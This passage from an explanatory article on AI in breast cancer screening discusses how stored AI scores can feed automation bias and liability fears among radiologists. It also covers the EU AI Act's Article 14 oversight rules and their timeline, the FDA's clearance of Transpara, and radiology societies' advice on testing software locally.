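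To see how this could affect a decision, suppose a reader considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. The reader should then recall a woman if her chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If a stored warning makes a miss seem a third worse, roughly the increase in blame in the brain-bleed case, the ratio becomes about 27 to 1 and the threshold falls to 1 in 28, or 3.6%. The reader would then recall a woman with a 4% chance of cancer whom they would otherwise have cleared. The real effect would probably be smaller, because liability is only part of what makes a missed cancer bad for a reader.

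A stored low score could have the opposite effect. The mock jurors were somewhat less likely to blame a radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, though this gap (50% against 56%) is much smaller. Fear of liability could therefore encourage readers to agree with the software whether its score is high or low, though the pressure to recall would be stronger. In a programme's records, this would look like automation bias even if the readers had little trust in the software.

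There is some evidence that storing AI results affects readers. Brady and colleagues write that sending the results to the hospital's image archive "has been shown to increase automation bias among radiologists". They add that other doctors can then see the results without knowing how accurate the software is.

Deleting the results would avoid these problems but make it harder to investigate mistakes. PRAIM could count the cancers found after alerts only because it logged the alerts and the responses to them. A programme could instead store the reader's first opinion and the software's local error rates alongside the score, so that anyone reviewing the case later would know how often such an alert is false.

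### What European law requires

The EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The company that supplies the system must enable the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and watch for unexpected performance
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on it automatically or too much
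- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The article requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools" but does not specify their design. A supplier could show a grade, a percentage, a heatmap or a combination of these, as long as users can interpret the output and overrule it. The article requires two people to confirm matches from certain biometric identification systems, with some exceptions, but it has no such rule for medical images, so it would not prevent a screening programme from using one reader instead of two.

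Making users aware of automation bias may do little to reduce it, especially when the software misses something. Skitka found this when she taught students about such errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and so does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A hospital may buy well-designed software and still give its readers too little time to question the results.

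Article 14 does not yet apply to screening software. The law firm Taylor Wessing says that AI-enabled medical devices fall under the Act's high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed when these rules take effect. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

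The requirements could still change before then. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* reports that the political agreement behind the July regulation allowed for limits on the Act's requirements where medical device law already has similar ones. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a much broader exemption that would free AI-based medical devices from most of the Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*. German testing organisations were still warning against such an exemption in September 2026, in their association's press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*.

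### What the FDA and professional societies ask for

The FDA's clearance of Transpara lets readers see its output before they form their own opinion. The radiologists studied by Lebovitz and colleagues had to form theirs first, and the mock-juror results suggest that Transpara users would be wise to do the same.

To interpret a particular score, a reader would need to know how often women in the local population with that score have cancer. The performance figures from ScreenPoint's test for the FDA do not include that rate.

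In a joint statement from radiology societies in the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, Brady and colleagues advise hospitals to test software on their own patients before using it. They consider positive and negative predictive values at the local rate of disease more relevant to readers than AUC, sensitivity or specificity. They also recommend that hospitals sort the software's false positives and, where possible, its false negatives into types, so that readers know which mistakes to expect.

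The statement advises repeating these tests whenever the software or the imaging equipment changes in a relevant way. In one example it gives, a breast screening product's recall rate changed so much after an update that the threshold had to be reset. Many hospitals may not run these checks. In a survey the statement cites, a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess their software's accuracy.

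The societies also ask hospitals to consider, for each kind of software error, how often it happens, how likely staff are to notice it, how likely they are to correct it, and how much harm it would do if they did not. A missed cancer could therefore be a greater risk than a false prompt even if it happened far less often.

The statement is more cautious about the design of the display. It says that radiologists should be able to correct the software's results in the image archive, and warns against giving them too many complicated interfaces. It cites Tang and colleagues' result in favour of text alone, but does not recommend text over scores or heatmaps, and calls for more research into how people and AI should work together.
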